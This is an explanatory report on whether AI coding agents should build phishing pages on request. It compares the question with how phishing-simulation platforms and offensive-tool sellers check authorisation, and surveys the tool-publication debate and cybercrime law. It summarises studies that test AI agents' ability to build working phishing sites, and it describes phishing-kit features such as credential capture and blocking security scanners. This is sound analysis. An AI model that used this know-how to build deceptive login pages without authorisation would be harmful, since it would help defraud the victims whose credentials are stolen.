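# Offensive security tool norms as a precedent for phishing-page requests to coding agents

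## Phishing pages, simulated attacks and requests to a coding agent

Phishing is fraud in which someone poses as a trusted organisation or person, by message or on a website, to get people to hand over passwords, card numbers or other secrets. Many phishing attacks depend on a phishing page, which imitates a page the victim already trusts, usually a login page, and sends whatever the victim types to the attacker.

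Companies also build phishing pages, or pay specialists to build them, and send their own employees a link to see who falls for it. An industry supplies software for these tests and other simulated attacks. Criminals use some of the same software. Some suppliers require evidence of permission before a customer can run a test, such as proof that the customer controls the domain in the employees' email addresses.

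A coding agent is an AI system that writes, runs and changes software on a user's instructions, and a user can ask one for a phishing page in ordinary English. The company behind the agent has to decide whether the agent should build the page, decline, or build it only for people who have passed some check. Security professionals have already faced much the same choice over their own tools, so their experience is the obvious place to look for guidance, though it is less clear how much of it applies to coding agents.

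### The parts of a phishing operation

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes security standards for federal agencies, lists eight definitions of *phishing* from government publications in its glossary. Some require a fake website and others only a deceptive message, but all require deceiving someone. By that standard, a copy of a bank's login page on a programmer's laptop becomes phishing only when someone uses it on a person who believes it is real.

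*Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (Malloy and Bissyande, 2026) divides a phishing campaign into reconnaissance, building the website, writing the messages and launching. The website work is worth dividing further because different people and companies can supply the parts.

The attacker begins by choosing whom to deceive and which site to copy. In *Phishing attacks*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) describes both mass campaigns, which go indiscriminately to millions of inboxes, and spear-phishing, which attackers tailor to one company or even one employee, often with details from the organisation's website and staff social media accounts. One operator may do both. *A Case Study of a Phishing Cluster Targeting German Universities* (2026) traced 270 related phishing sites up to October 2023, of which 164 had an identifiable target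 institution and 106 had no particular target.

Attackers next need an imitation page, and many do not make their own. They use a phishing kit, which is ready-made software for running phishing sites, or rent one with hosting and support included, which is known as phishing-as-a-service. *An Analysis of Architectural and Operational Dynamics of Phishkits in the Wild* (Ousat, Tofighi and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,300 kits from 2020 to 2023. Kits often come with several imitation pages, such as bank logins and email portals, and 22 of the kits examined copied Bank of America.

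A phishing page that looks right may still steal nothing, because it also has to capture what visitors type and send it to the attacker. In *PhishGen*, Ji, Kim and colleagues (2026) count a page as functional only if all of these steps work. By this test, 38.7% of the AI-made pages that displayed properly were functional, compared with 57.8% of a sample of 64 real phishing kits, though three of the 14 models tested had a higher rate than the kits.

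The page then needs a server and a plausible web address. The hosting firm, the seller of the address, and security firms that scan the web for fakes can then notice it. Finally, the attacker sends the lure, an email or text message that brings the victim to the page. The attacker has to get the message through spam filters and the page past browsers that block known phishing sites.

So whoever builds the page supplies the imitation of the real site and the means of capturing what victims enter, and the attacker must still find the rest. The page is not a trivial contribution, though. According to Malloy and Bissyande, the cost of copying and hosting real sites has helped keep spear-phishing from wider use, and an attacker who cannot program may be unable to get past this step.

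### Simulated phishing, penetration tests and red teams

In simulated phishing, an organisation runs a fake attack on its own staff. Employees get a message modelled on a real phishing message, and those who click the link or type a password typically get instruction on what they missed. *Phishing Your Staff*, from the UK's Centre for Research and Evidence on Security Threats (CREST), gives the usual reasons for the exercise. It identifies susceptible staff, teaches them when they are about to make the mistake, and gives managers figures to track over time.

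Some in the field doubt that simulated phishing is a good idea. The NCSC warns that no training can teach people to spot every phishing message, that punishing those who click starts to resemble entrapment, and that employees who fear for their jobs stop reporting mistakes. It mentions that some companies instead have staff write their own phishing emails. There is real demand for simulated phishing, but anyone arguing that a coding agent should meet it cannot assume that every simulation makes an organisation safer.

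Simulated phishing is part of a wider practice of attacking systems with the owner's consent. In a penetration test, specialists try to break into a system "using the same tools and techniques as an adversary might", according to the NCSC's *CHECK penetration testing*, which describes a British scheme for authorised tests of government bodies and critical infrastructure. A red team emulates an attacker on a larger scale. The US government defines it, in the IADC Lexicon's *Red Team* entry, as a group "authorized and organized" to do this. Under the federal security control that ATO Pathways reproduces, red team exercises assess how well the whole organisation defends itself and may include deceiving people by email or telephone.

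Most of what separates this work from crime, starting with permission, can't be seen on the page itself. In its *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008), NIST tells testers to settle the rules and get management's written approval during a planning phase, before any testing begins. It also tells them not to rely entirely on the client. If the client supplies a list of internet addresses to attack, testers should first confirm that the client controls the public ones. Checking permission against evidence is an old practice in security testing that AI companies did not invent.

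The recipients also differ. A simulation goes to the organisation's own people, while an attacker writes to people who have not agreed to take part. The organisation running a simulation often adjusts its filters to let the test messages through.

An employer who wants to know whether someone would give up a password only needs a record that the person typed one, not the password itself. NIST wants the results used to improve security, not to single out individuals. For comparison, Ousat and colleagues monitored some of the messaging accounts to which live phishing kits were sending stolen data. Over 101 days they found 370 sets of credit card details and 425 of the one-time codes that banks and other services text to customers.

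A case from August 2018 shows how little of this an outsider can see. Lookout (2018), a security firm, reported that its software flagged a new website less than half an hour after it went live. Over the next hour and a half, the firm's researchers watched the site become a convincing copy of a login page belonging to NGP VAN, which supplies technology to the US Democratic Party. The real page led to VoteBuilder, the party's national voter database. Lookout warned the Democratic National Committee (DNC), the hosting company and NGP VAN. NGP VAN's staff first made sure that the warning was not itself a phishing attempt. The hosting company took the site down within hours, before anyone had sent a phishing message, and the DNC contacted federal law enforcement.

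Barrow (2018), in *Hacking attempt into Democrat voter files was actually a phishing test*, reported for the Associated Press that the phishing page was a test by a technology company the Michigan Democratic Party had hired. "This was an unauthorized test, not an attack," the DNC's security chief, Bob Lord, told Barrow. Professionals who examined the live page and its hosting had mistaken it for an attack, understandably, since the copy was reportedly exact. Only an investigation of who held the hosting account showed that it was a test.

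Lord's phrase also suggests that permission can be genuine and still come from someone who is not in a position to give all of it. The builders had a client's permission, but the DNC had not agreed to the test, and according to SecurityWeek neither had VoteBuilder or its vendors. Gizmodo's *DNC Now Says Hacking Attempt Was Just a Phishing Test* noted that using NGP VAN's name and logo might raise separate legal concerns.

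### Permission and proof

A phishing page is dual-use, meaning that the same content or code serves legitimate and harmful ends. According to SC Media, OpenAI has said more broadly that attack and defence in computer security rest on the same foundation. Phishing pages are an extreme case because a security tester's page and a thief's can be identical.

Authorisation is permission to run a test, given by someone with authority over the systems and people involved. A supplier can learn whether a test is authorised through attestation or verification. Attestation means the user states that the test has permission, perhaps by ticking a box, and nobody checks. Verification means the supplier checks the user's identity, organisation or permission against evidence beyond the user's own word.

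Attestation becomes less reliable as people learn what to say. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* discusses a user who tells an AI model that they are a nurse in order to get medical information. Once word gets around that the claim works, anyone can make it, so Mowshowitz concludes that in the long run the model can trust only signals that are hard to fake. On this view, an AI model's rules have to keep working after most users roughly know them.

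Permission is what makes a test legitimate, but suppliers can verify who somebody is much more easily than what that person is allowed to do. In the 2018 case, the contractor was a real company with a real client and would presumably have passed an identity check, but it might not have passed a check of its permission to imitate NGP VAN.

Gating means giving a capability only to users who have passed a check. OpenAI did this in August 2026 with GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model it trained to refuse fewer dual-use security requests. The model is available only through a programme for vetted users, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday*.

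### What a coding agent adds to a chatbot

When a chatbot writes code, the user still has to put it into files, install its dependencies, run it and work out why it fails. A coding agent does those things itself. Malloy and Bissyande, who tested 40 models on a site-copying task, describe agents that create files, download software, run commands and read the resulting errors. They focused on users with little or no programming skill and set the software to approve every command automatically, so no human intervened between the request and the finished site.

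A coding agent can turn a one-sentence request into a working phishing site, and could put it online if it also has access to a hosting account. The agent also has more evidence of the user's purpose than a chatbot does, because it may see the project's other files, the site's intended address and the user's later requests. A thief can remove signs of fraud from this evidence or keep it from the agent.

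### Two people send the same sentence

Suppose a security manager at an insurance company is planning a phishing exercise. The manager has the directors' written approval and a list of staff, and will record only who types something into the fake login form. Meanwhile, a thief plans to email the same company's employees and sell their passwords. Both send a coding agent the same one-sentence request for a working copy of the company's login page.

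The agent can learn from the sentence which page the user wants copied and that the copy should work. It can guess that the user lacks the time or skill to make one by hand. All of this applies equally to the manager and the thief. The agent can't learn from the sentence whether the insurer has agreed, who will receive the link or where the passwords will go, and these facts determine whether the project is a test or a crime.

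The manager could add a line explaining the exercise, but the thief could just as easily type that line or anything else the manager might say, so more conversation helps only so much. A request to hide the page from security companies would look worse, but it wouldn't settle the matter. Ousat and colleagues found that 600 of their 1,300 kits blocked visitors from places such as security firms and search engines, and a red team whose job is to copy real attackers could want that feature too.

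Other people might send the same sentence. A web developer at the insurer could be rebuilding the login page, or a student could be practising on a familiar design. How often a coding agent would help a thief by building the page depends on what share of the senders are thieves, and the agent can't tell that from the wording of a single request.

### Refuse, gate or allow

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, starts from a general rule that the model follows instructions unless they fall into categories that call for refusal or a safer partial answer (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI has since revised the document, but a rule of this kind does not settle the hard question of how to classify a request that is innocent from one sender and criminal from another.

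If the agent refuses everyone, neither the thief nor the manager gets help, and the manager has to buy a phishing platform or build the page another way. If the company gates the capability, the manager can get the page after passing a check, and the result depends on how well the check screens out thieves and how many honest users it turns away. If the agent builds the page for anyone who asks, the manager gets it without a check, and hosting companies, email filters and the police have to stop the thief.

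The security industry has tried versions of all this, but an industry's use of a practice is weak evidence that the practice is right, or even that it works. The precedent applies to coding agents only if they share whatever made the practice work for the older tools. A web-hosted phishing platform sends the test messages itself, so it can restrict a test to addresses at a domain the customer has proved it controls. The makers of a free phishing simulator that a company downloads and runs on its own machines can't control where the messages go. A coding agent's operator can see the account and the request and can block the user, as a platform can, but once the agent has handed over the files, the user can take them anywhere, as with the downloaded simulator.

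## How phishing platforms and tool sellers check that use is authorised

Suppliers of phishing simulators and other offensive security tools (software that carries out or imitates attacks to test defences) use four main checks, and some suppliers use more than one. The checks range from a sentence on a download page to an inquiry into the buyer's business. They can be ranked only roughly by strictness because they concern different things. Domain verification is about the people who will receive the test, while vetting is about whoever is paying for the tool.

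| Check | Who checks | What, and when | What the supplier controls afterwards | Usual sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice or click-through promise | Nobody | At most a promise of lawful use, on first running the program | Support and future versions | None in practice |
| Contractual warranty | Nobody at sign-up, though the supplier may audit later | The customer's word that it has permission, on subscribing | The account, and usually the sending and hosting | Suspension, termination, claims for damages |
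| Domain verification | The platform's software or staff | Control of the recipients' domain, before the first test or at every launch | Recipients, sending, hosting and often the captured data | Refusal to send |
| Vetting of buyers | The seller's staff | The buyer's identity and business, before the sale | The licence, updates and support | Refusal to sell, or loss of the licence |

### Notices and click-through promises

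Gophish is a free program for running phishing simulations on the user's own machines. Gophish's *License* is the standard MIT licence, which lets anyone who obtains a copy use it "without restriction" as long as further copies keep the copyright notice. It has no clause about authorisation, so someone who used Gophish to steal passwords would break criminal law but not the licence. Gophish therefore ranks just below tools that only require users to promise that their use is authorised.

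Polish developer Kuba Gretzky wrote Evilginx, another free phishing framework. It relays a visitor's traffic to the real website and captures the login, which defeats many two-step login checks. On the project's page, Gretzky acknowledges that criminals can use it and says it belongs only in legitimate penetration tests "with written permission from to-be-phished parties". NIST tells testers to obtain similar permission. But Gretzky releases the code under a BSD licence, whose standard text has no condition about purpose, so the licence doesn't require users to follow his rule. The rule is also loosely worded, since "to-be-phished parties" could mean the company or each of its employees, and it doesn't obviously cover the business whose login page the visitor thinks they are using.

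Gretzky won't supply the configuration files that adapt Evilginx to a particular website or help anyone write them, but he advises users to look for ones that other people have written.

The Social-Engineer Toolkit, by David Kennedy, founder of the security firm TrustedSec, asks users to accept terms of use. Kali Linux, a version of Linux for security testers, reproduces the text shown when the program starts. Users must answer yes or no, once only, to terms that restrict the toolkit to lawful purposes and prohibit malicious use without permission from the company being assessed. Yet a few lines earlier the same text invites people to "do whatever you want with it" if they credit the authors, and the BSD licence printed above that permits anyone to modify the program, so it may be unclear what users have agreed to. *The Social-Engineer Toolkit (SET)*, Kennedy's more recent front page for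 the project, requires testers to have explicit permission and an established scope, and forbids using the toolkit on people without their consent.

According to TrustedSec's *The Social Engineering Toolkit (SET)*, people have downloaded the program more than two million times. A click-through promise of authorised use may remind an honest tester to get the paperwork in order, and it might later help a prosecutor show that a dishonest one knew the rules, but it doesn't show beforehand which testers are honest. Once a user has agreed, the program's author has no account to close or server to switch off, and may never find out who is using it.

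### Warranties in platform contracts

Customers of a simulation platform that runs as a web service have accounts and usually receive invoices. Their contract typically contains a warranty, a formal statement by the customer that something is true, and the customer is legally liable if it isn't.

The security firm NCC Group offers a phishing portal called Piranha. The portal's Asia-Pacific terms require clients to enter only their own employees' work email addresses and to make sure they have all necessary consents and permissions (NCC Group, 2023). NCC may suspend a client that breaks the agreement. The client must also cover claims that third parties bring over the service, unless NCC's own breach caused the loss. These terms make the client liable for missing permissions without requiring NCC to check for them. For example, if a bank sued over a fake copy of its login page, the client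 would presumably pay.

Attack Simulator, a Romanian company, has more detailed *Terms of Use*. Subscribers may send campaigns only to employees they have marked as targets, and must first tell those employees about the training programme and obtain their consent. The company reserves the right to monitor email domains and patterns of use, and to demand documents showing that users belong to the subscriber's organisation.

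The penalties rise with each offence. Attack Simulator suspends the first unauthorised account and gives the subscriber 48 hours to review all the others. A second offence brings a week's suspension and a penalty of half a month's fee, and a third ends the subscription with no refund and a permanent ban. In severe cases the company can end the subscription immediately and report suspected crimes to the authorities. Most of these penalties concern outsiders getting accounts, and some of the motive looks commercial, since "competitive intelligence" is among the severe violations. But the terms separately forbid real attacks, and the company reserves the right to apply the same measures to any other misuse.

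Customers of Phish Insight, a phishing simulation service from the security company Trend Micro, can accept the contract by ticking a box at sign-up. Trend Micro's *Terms of Use* (2024) permit internal phishing drills. They also allow a consultancy to run drills for its clients if it accepts full responsibility for what those clients do with the service. Customers may not use the tool to decide whether to dismiss someone, which partly addresses the NCSC's worry about employees who fear for their jobs. Another clause forbids using the tool "to impersonate any person or entity". Taken literally, that would rule out most simulated phishing, so it is probably boilerplate from ordinary website terms, and customers cannot tell from it whether a fake bank email is acceptable.

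A warranty is still the customer's own attestation that use is authorised, and nobody has to compare the uploaded list of "employees" with a staff directory. A contract improves on a click-through promise only later, when the supplier knows whom to pursue and can stop the service. A thief using a false identity has little to fear from an indemnity clause, but still loses the campaign when the platform closes the account.

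### Domain verification

An internet domain's settings are stored in the domain name system (DNS), the public directory computers use to find the domain's website and deliver its email. One kind of setting, the TXT record, holds free text. Anyone can read a TXT record, but only someone with access to the domain's settings can add one, so platforms use these records to check a customer's connection with the people it wants to test.

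Ian Muscat's *Domain Verification via DNS* describes how PhishDeck, a phishing simulation platform, verifies a customer's domain. The customer enters the domain in the account settings and chooses DNS as the method, and PhishDeck displays a TXT record. The customer adds this record to the domain, then presses a button in PhishDeck to check for it. The change usually takes about 15 minutes to register, and occasionally as long as 48 hours. Once PhishDeck finds the record, the customer can send simulated phishing messages to addresses at that domain. The verification lasts as long as the record remains, so whoever runs the domain should be able to withdraw it by deleting the record.

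This proves that someone with access to the domain's settings cooperated with the account holder, but not that a director approved the test or even knew about it.

PhishDeck also has a quicker method, which Muscat's *Domain Verification via email* describes. The customer picks an administrative mailbox at the domain from a set that PhishDeck allows, and the platform sends a link to it. Clicking the link verifies the domain for a year, but it shows only that someone could read that mailbox that day. A consultant who verified a client's domain in January and lost the contract in March might still have it verified in November, unless someone removed it.

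Phish Insight checks more often, each time a customer starts a simulation. According to Trend Micro, each account has its own 40-character key, which the customer adds to the domain as a TXT record. The service looks up the domains in the recipients' email addresses and sends the messages if it finds the key. If the list includes people at two domains, both need the record. Because every account has a different key, one customer can't rely on a record that another has added. And because the service checks at each launch, an organisation can prevent the next simulation by removing the key.

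Trend Micro says openly that this check requires the customer to show "basic ownership or the capability to contact the administrator" of the recipients' domain. The company supplies a sample email in which an employee asks the IT department to add the key. In an organisation with an IT department, the check therefore brings in a second person. That administrator might ask who approved the exercise or might add the key without asking, and Trend Micro can't tell which happened.

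The check is much stronger against outsiders than this suggests. Someone who can edit a company's DNS settings can already redirect its email, which is a greater power than sending its staff a fake login page. A criminal could register and verify a new domain, but could then phish only the mailboxes at that domain.

Exceptions weaken the check, however. Trend Micro allowed unverified users of Trend Vision One, its larger security product, to send simulations to up to five people, according to the product's instructions. Five recipients are enough for spear-phishing, though too few for a training programme. The instructions under the product's newer name, TrendAI Vision One, do not include this exception, and users cannot select any recipients until they have signed in with an account at a verified domain. The check has also become easier to complete, because the system now looks for new records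 every 15 minutes and verifies a domain automatically when it finds one.

KnowBe4, which sells security training and simulated phishing, starts each new customer with only the domain used to sign up, according to its *Managing Multi-Domain Environments*. To add another domain, the customer must own or control it and add a DNS TXT record. Subdomains of a domain already on the account need no new record. KnowBe4 applies the same requirements to the domains of partners and managed accounts, according to its *Partner and Multi Account Add and Verify Domains*.

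To activate an additional domain on Symantec's Phishing Readiness platform, the customer fills in a form and the supplier checks the public registration records to see who owns the domain. If those records are private, the supplier asks for ownership documents, a TXT record or a small file on the domain's website. Broadcom's *How to Activate Additional Domains for the Phishing Readiness Platform* gives liability as the reason, so the checks protect the platform as well as the recipients. CyberPilot, another training company, emails a confirmation link. Its *Domain verification* says the aim is to keep simulations from reaching personal email addresses and unintended recipients.

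The antivirus company ESET comes closest to checking that tests are authorised. According to its *Verify a domain and permanently authorize phishing tests*, the customer gives the email address of a contact, such as an IT administrator, who must press a button to authorise tests on the domain. This contact is agreeing to phishing tests, whereas an administrator who adds a TXT record may have little idea what it is for. But the customer chooses the contact, and the permission is open-ended, so this falls short of the written approval that NIST recommends.

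Microsoft limits its simulation service to the customer's own Microsoft 365 system. Microsoft's *Attack simulation training deployment considerations and FAQ* confirms that a campaign can't target people at another organisation. The service also removes guests and inactive users from the list before sending anything. Microsoft's *Get started using Attack simulation training* describes a role that lets people write a simulated attack for an administrator to launch later. The service depends on audit logs of what users and administrators do, so the customer has a record if an administrator misuses it.

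### What a hosted platform still controls

Domain verification works because the platform usually runs the rest of the simulation too. Trend Micro provides the sending domains and web addresses for its simulations. According to its terms, Attack Simulator uses SendGrid to send its simulated attacks and Digital Ocean and Hetzner to host the web pages. A campaign therefore depends on several businesses besides the customer, any of which could cut it off.

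The platform may also control what happens to passwords typed into its simulated phishing pages. Microsoft's service discards whatever an employee types into its fake sign-in pages and records only that the employee fell for the test, so a dishonest administrator at the customer can't use the standard page to collect colleagues' passwords. Microsoft acknowledges that employees can still forward a simulated message outside the organisation, but an outsider who followed the link and typed a password should lose nothing.

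Because platforms control who receives a simulated phishing message and what happens to the data recipients enter, they can safely be permissive about its content. Microsoft lets customers write their own simulated attacks and strongly recommends that they reuse real phishing messages from their region.

A large phishing test also tends to need help from the customer's email administrators. KnowBe4 requires customers to be able to let its messages through their filters, and Trend Micro publishes its sending addresses so that customers can do the same. These measures are mainly meant to get the test delivered, but they also make it harder for one employee to run a campaign in secret.

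If verification fails, the platform doesn't send the messages. It doesn't need to decide whether the customer is a criminal, a careless consultant or someone who mistyped a TXT record. This makes the check attractive, since a mistaken refusal usually only delays an honest customer, who can see how to fix the problem.

### Vetting the buyer

Some tools run on the buyer's own machines, so the supplier has no such control. Sellers of the more powerful ones vet the buyer instead.

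The best-known example is Cobalt Strike, sold by the software company Fortra. Red teams use it mainly to imitate what an intruder does after getting into a network, so its purpose is wider than phishing. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* says that Fortra vets the security professionals who buy licences and requires them to follow usage restrictions and export controls. The same announcement describes a joint campaign against cracked copies, which criminals had altered to run without a licence. *On the Ethics of Using LLMs for Offensive Security* (Happe and Cito, 2025) says that sellers of commercial tools of this type often run background checks on potential buyers, while open-source tools for the same job, such as Mythic and Havoc, are available to anyone.

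Outflank, a Dutch company that sells a set of red-team tools, states in *Request Pricing* that it limits sales to "responsible buyers", and it asks each applicant to summarise what they plan to do with the tools. In its reply to applicants, Outflank attributes the vetting to requirements from various government entities and lists 20 countries where the tools are unavailable, including Russia, North Korea and Ukraine, though many defenders in Ukraine have reason to want realistic tests. This vetting is partly export compliance. Export rules largely govern which countries and organisations can get a product, so a buyer can satisfy them without having permission from any particular target.

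Gretzky has moved part of Evilginx to this model. He sells the full version, Evilginx Pro, privately to security firms and personally screens buyers to confirm that they work for legitimate companies, according to The Record's *Evilginx's creator reckons with the dark side of red-team tools*. In a later version of his project page, available through RepoMind's *kgretzky / evilginx2*, Gretzky says the release came after more than two years of development, "hundreds of manual company verifications" and trouble with export regulations. Pro has features that help a phishing site avoid detection, so it is reasonable to check its buyers more strictly.

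The free version is still online. Gretzky told The Record that he had removed its most dangerous features and added markers that let researchers recognise when it is being used. He said he knew he was helping criminals "by proxy", but he also wanted people who couldn't afford Pro to be able to test their defences. So he uses a notice for the free version and vetting for Pro, which is more capable.

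His count shows that one developer managed hundreds of manual checks for a specialist product, though with delays. TrustedSec's two million downloads are roughly ten thousand times as many, and a seller would need a very different sort of organisation to make the same inquiries about each one.

After a sale, the seller has much less control than a hosted platform does. Fortra has changed the software's protections to stop older methods of cracking it, asks file-sharing sites to remove stolen copies, and helps customers find out whether their licences have been compromised. These measures are meant to keep the tool among people who bought it. If an approved buyer attacks somebody without permission, Fortra can presumably end the licence, but only after learning of the attack.

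This is why the ladder is only rough. A vetted red team can point its software at a company that never agreed to a test, and the seller might not know. A PhishDeck customer may not have been vetted, but it still can't use the platform to send a message to a domain it hasn't verified. Vetting is the better check of the customer and domain verification the better check of the target, so a supplier that wanted assurance about both would need to do both.

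### Permission from the imitated company

None of these procedures includes getting consent from the company whose page or name appears in the test. All the checks apply to the customer, and domain verification covers the domain in the recipients' addresses.

Sometimes this check is enough. If the insurance company's security manager tests staff with a copy of the insurer's own login page, and the page and the staff's email addresses share a domain, one TXT record shows a connection with both. If the manager copies a bank's page instead, the record at the insurer's domain is no evidence that the bank agreed, and the platform would have to ask the bank to add a record too to get comparable evidence. Similarly, verifying the Michigan Democratic Party's email domain in 2018 would not have shown that NGP VAN agreed to that test.

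Platforms can tolerate this gap because of the other things they control. The bank's customers don't receive the message and, on a service like Microsoft's, nobody collects the passwords. The main problem for outsiders is false alarms. Google Safe Browsing, which warns Chrome users about dangerous sites, blocks some of Microsoft's simulated phishing pages as deceptive, and Microsoft works with such services to have its pages allowed.

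A working copy of the bank's page on someone's own server has none of the limits of a hosted simulation. Whoever holds the copy can send the link to the bank's customers and keep what they type, even if the person who asked for it once proved control of another domain. The bank's permission would therefore be much more important evidence for a standalone page than for a hosted simulation, but the phishing-simulation industry has no established procedure for checking it.

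## The case for building the page on request

Someone who asks a coding agent for a phishing page could often download a free tool that does much of the same job. Security professionals publish these tools, and have had to defend doing so against colleagues who think it mostly helps criminals. Their defence is also the best argument for an agent that builds the page for anyone who asks. Much of the law supports them too, though someone who makes a page for one customer faces more legal risk than someone who publishes a tool for everybody.

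### Why security professionals publish attack tools

The argument intensified at the end of 2019, when Richard Bejtlich, an intrusion detection specialist, objected on Twitter to an update of Empire, a free tool for controlling computers after a break-in. Andrew Thompson then circulated a blog post against the unrestricted release of offensive security tools. Critics complained that publication gives every attacker capabilities that only a few once had, a complaint that also appears in TechRadar's *Security community tools help intruders*. Daniel Miessler, a security writer, described the exchange while working out his own view. The fullest reply to Thompson was *Misconceptions Regarding "Offensive Security Tools"*, a blog post published that December by a member of a volunteer red team.

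Supporters of publishing offensive security tools argue first that an organisation learns from being attacked by its own side. Miessler was about to tell Bejtlich that red teams use these tools to convince defenders to take a threat seriously, but the researcher Amit Serper made the point before him. "The red team's purpose is to improve the blue team," Serper wrote, referring to the defenders. The security blogger scriptjunkie, who mapped the arguments on both sides, lists the argument that testers without attack code can't demonstrate the true risk, so most of their clients would be unprepared for a real intrusion.

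Both blogs cite Mimikatz, a tool that extracts passwords from the memory of Windows computers. According to scriptjunkie, its publication led to new protections in Windows against that whole class of attack. This is good evidence for publishing Mimikatz, which exposed a weakness that Microsoft could fix. But a copied login page exposes nothing new about the bank's software. A company that runs a phishing exercise can learn how well its own staff and email filters handle phishing, but this is useful only if the company then changes something. Miessler's support for publication is similarly conditional. He leans heavily towards more tools where organisations can learn from them, and would discuss controls where they can't.

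Supporters of publication also argue that attackers will get tools anyway. Serper expected that without Empire, sophisticated hacking groups would write their own tools, which defenders would not have seen before. On this view a well-known tool is easier to defend against, because vendors can update security products to recognise it. *Misconceptions* adds that restricted tools leak. Criminals run cracked copies of Cobalt Strike although its seller vets buyers. A group called the Shadow Brokers even stole and published hacking tools from the US National Security Agency, which should be better able to keep its tools secret than a small software company.

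The NSA case is weaker support than it looks. The post acknowledges that attackers reused some of the leaked techniques in large malware attacks, though it credits the leak with getting the underlying flaws fixed. The failure of secrecy therefore seems to have helped attackers as well as defenders. PortSwigger's *Malware cartographers offer their insights* reports that both ransomware groups and government agencies use offensive security tools, but it doesn't establish how many of them could have managed without these tools.

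Restrictions do harm even if they slow some criminals down. People who can't pay for training or commercial software learn from published code, then publish their own to show employers what they can do. scriptjunkie's outline describes this as a benefit both to the newcomers and to the whole industry, which gets a larger pool of talent. *Misconceptions* makes a related complaint about gatekeepers, that limits on access only handicap "the weakest and most vulnerable". Its author's red team plays the attackers in a student competition, has no budget for licensed tools and writes its own on nights and weekends. A team like this might be unable to pass a seller's background check or pay for the tools, though a large consultancy could do both.

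*Misconceptions* argues that whoever chooses how to use an attack tool is responsible for that use. It compares these tools to wireless cameras, which one buyer uses to guard a shop and another to spy on people. Thompson agreed that criminals are the truly culpable party, so this premise supports the case less than its prominence suggests. A toolmaker can be much less guilty than a thief and still have made the theft easier, and an AI company deciding what its agent should build has reason to care about both.

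The two sides also differed less in practice than in their arguments. *Misconceptions* says that most red teams its author knows keep their tools private, because a secret tool stays effective for longer, and publish mainly to teach people about a technique. The first argument in scriptjunkie's outline against restrictions is that tool authors are best placed to decide what to share and how much. Applied to a coding agent, that argument would leave the choice to the AI company, which could build phishing pages for everyone or decline to.

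### The argument after AI

Patrick Fussell, who runs simulated attacks for IBM, returned to the dispute in 2026 and took a middle position in IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data*. He thinks the value of sharing among professionals usually outweighs the harm, provided they consider how prominently they publish and who will see it. But he doubts that this will remain true.

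Fussell's reason is that defenders used to have time before inexperienced attackers could use a published technique. Six years ago, those attackers had to set up a lab, debug failures and practise first. AI models now train on the published research and help their users carry out the techniques. He writes that "the gap between knowing a technique exists and being able to execute is narrowing." He expects the most advanced work to move into invitation-only groups, and he already sees conference speakers leaving out their code and vendors checking who can use their platforms.

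He admits that newcomers will find it harder to enter the field. He also counts it as a gain that the gap between professionals and everyone else will widen again, which is close to what *Misconceptions* warned about. IBM sells red-team services, so it would be on the advantaged side of that gap.

Fussell's forecast can support either policy for coding agents. If the delay protected defenders, an agent that builds a working site from one sentence removes what remains of it. But if experts do retreat into private groups, a coding agent may become the main way for a student or a small company to try a realistic attack, and refusals would hurt them more than they do today.

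Academic researchers who build AI attack tools have mostly continued to share their work openly. Happe and Cito reviewed 15 prototypes that use language models for penetration testing and found that 13 discussed ethics and 10 had released code or other materials. The developers usually built the tools because penetration tests are valuable but expensive, and they most often justified publishing by saying that defenders need to prepare. Happe and Cito conclude that people can release general-purpose AI attack tools much as they release traditional ones. To handle the extra risk from autonomous systems, they would keep a human in the loop, for example to approve destructive steps, rather than withhold the tools.

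They also found that a few of these developers argued inconsistently. One team reported that its system completed multistage attacks in five of ten test environments and partly succeeded in nine, then wrote in its ethics section that the system's limited abilities would limit the harm. A fifth of the papers argued that their prototype wasn't sophisticated enough for real-world use, an argument that no longer holds once someone improves the prototype.

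### What the law prohibits

Legislators faced the same dual-use problem, because a ban on everything a hacker might use would also have criminalised the work of people hired to test defences. So they usually made the crime depend on the maker's purpose or state of mind.

Article 6 of the main treaty, the Budapest Convention of 2001, requires countries to criminalise making, selling or distributing a program "designed or adapted primarily" for illegal access, interception, or interference with data or systems (Council of Europe, *Convention on Cybercrime*, 2025 edition). The person must act without right and intend someone to use the program for one of those offences. The article excludes work that isn't for committing an offence, such as the authorised testing or protection of a computer system. Countries may opt out of most of the article, but not the part about distributing passwords and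 access codes.

The word "primarily" was a compromise. According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report*, the drafters considered covering only devices designed exclusively for crime, but feared that prosecutors could hardly ever prove exclusive design. They also rejected covering every device, because guilt would then have depended on intent alone. The *Explanatory Report* says the wording they chose should exclude dual-use devices in most cases. The offence also requires direct intent, to avoid criminalising products made for legitimate purposes.

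Article 6 doesn't clearly cover phishing pages. According to the Council of Europe, the treaty's committee of member countries adopted a guidance note in 2013 that treats a forged web page of a financial institution as computer-related forgery. Forgery is an Article 7 offence, and Article 6 covers only tools for the offences in Articles 2 to 5. A prosecutor could still argue that a page for stealing passwords is a tool for illegal access, which is in Article 2. Otherwise the builder's liability would probably depend on the treaty's rule against aiding and abetting. That rule covers forgery and fraud, but it requires an intention that the offence take place, which a builder who merely suspects a customer doesn't have.

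Section 3A of Britain's Computer Misuse Act makes it a crime to make or supply an article, including a program or data, intending it to help someone commit an offence such as unauthorised access. It is also a crime to supply or offer one "believing that it is likely" to be used that way, even if the supplier doesn't want anyone to commit a crime. Both offences carry up to two years in prison. Section 3A has no separate exception for security testing, but a phishing page that a company uses on its own systems with full permission shouldn't be assisting unauthorised access.

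The Crown Prosecution Service's *Computer Misuse Act* guidance tells prosecutors in England and Wales that they must prove the supplier believed misuse was likely, and that "mere suspicion is not enough." They should look at what the article does and how much thought, if any, the supplier gave to who would use it. The guidance contrasts circulating an article to a closed, vetted list of security professionals with posting it openly. The law doesn't require suppliers to restrict access, but those who check their users may be in a better position.

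The official notes to the *Police and Justice Act 2006*, which created section 3A, say that when someone supplies many copies of an article, the prosecution has to prove its case about at least one particular copy. It isn't enough that the supplier believed a certain proportion would probably be used for crime. On this reading, a developer who publishes a phishing simulator and expects one download in ten to end up with a thief isn't guilty on the basis of that expectation alone. But if a freelance web designer copies a bank's login page for one client and believes this client probably means to steal passwords, handing over the page could be an offence, even if the designer would much prefer that the client didn't steal them.

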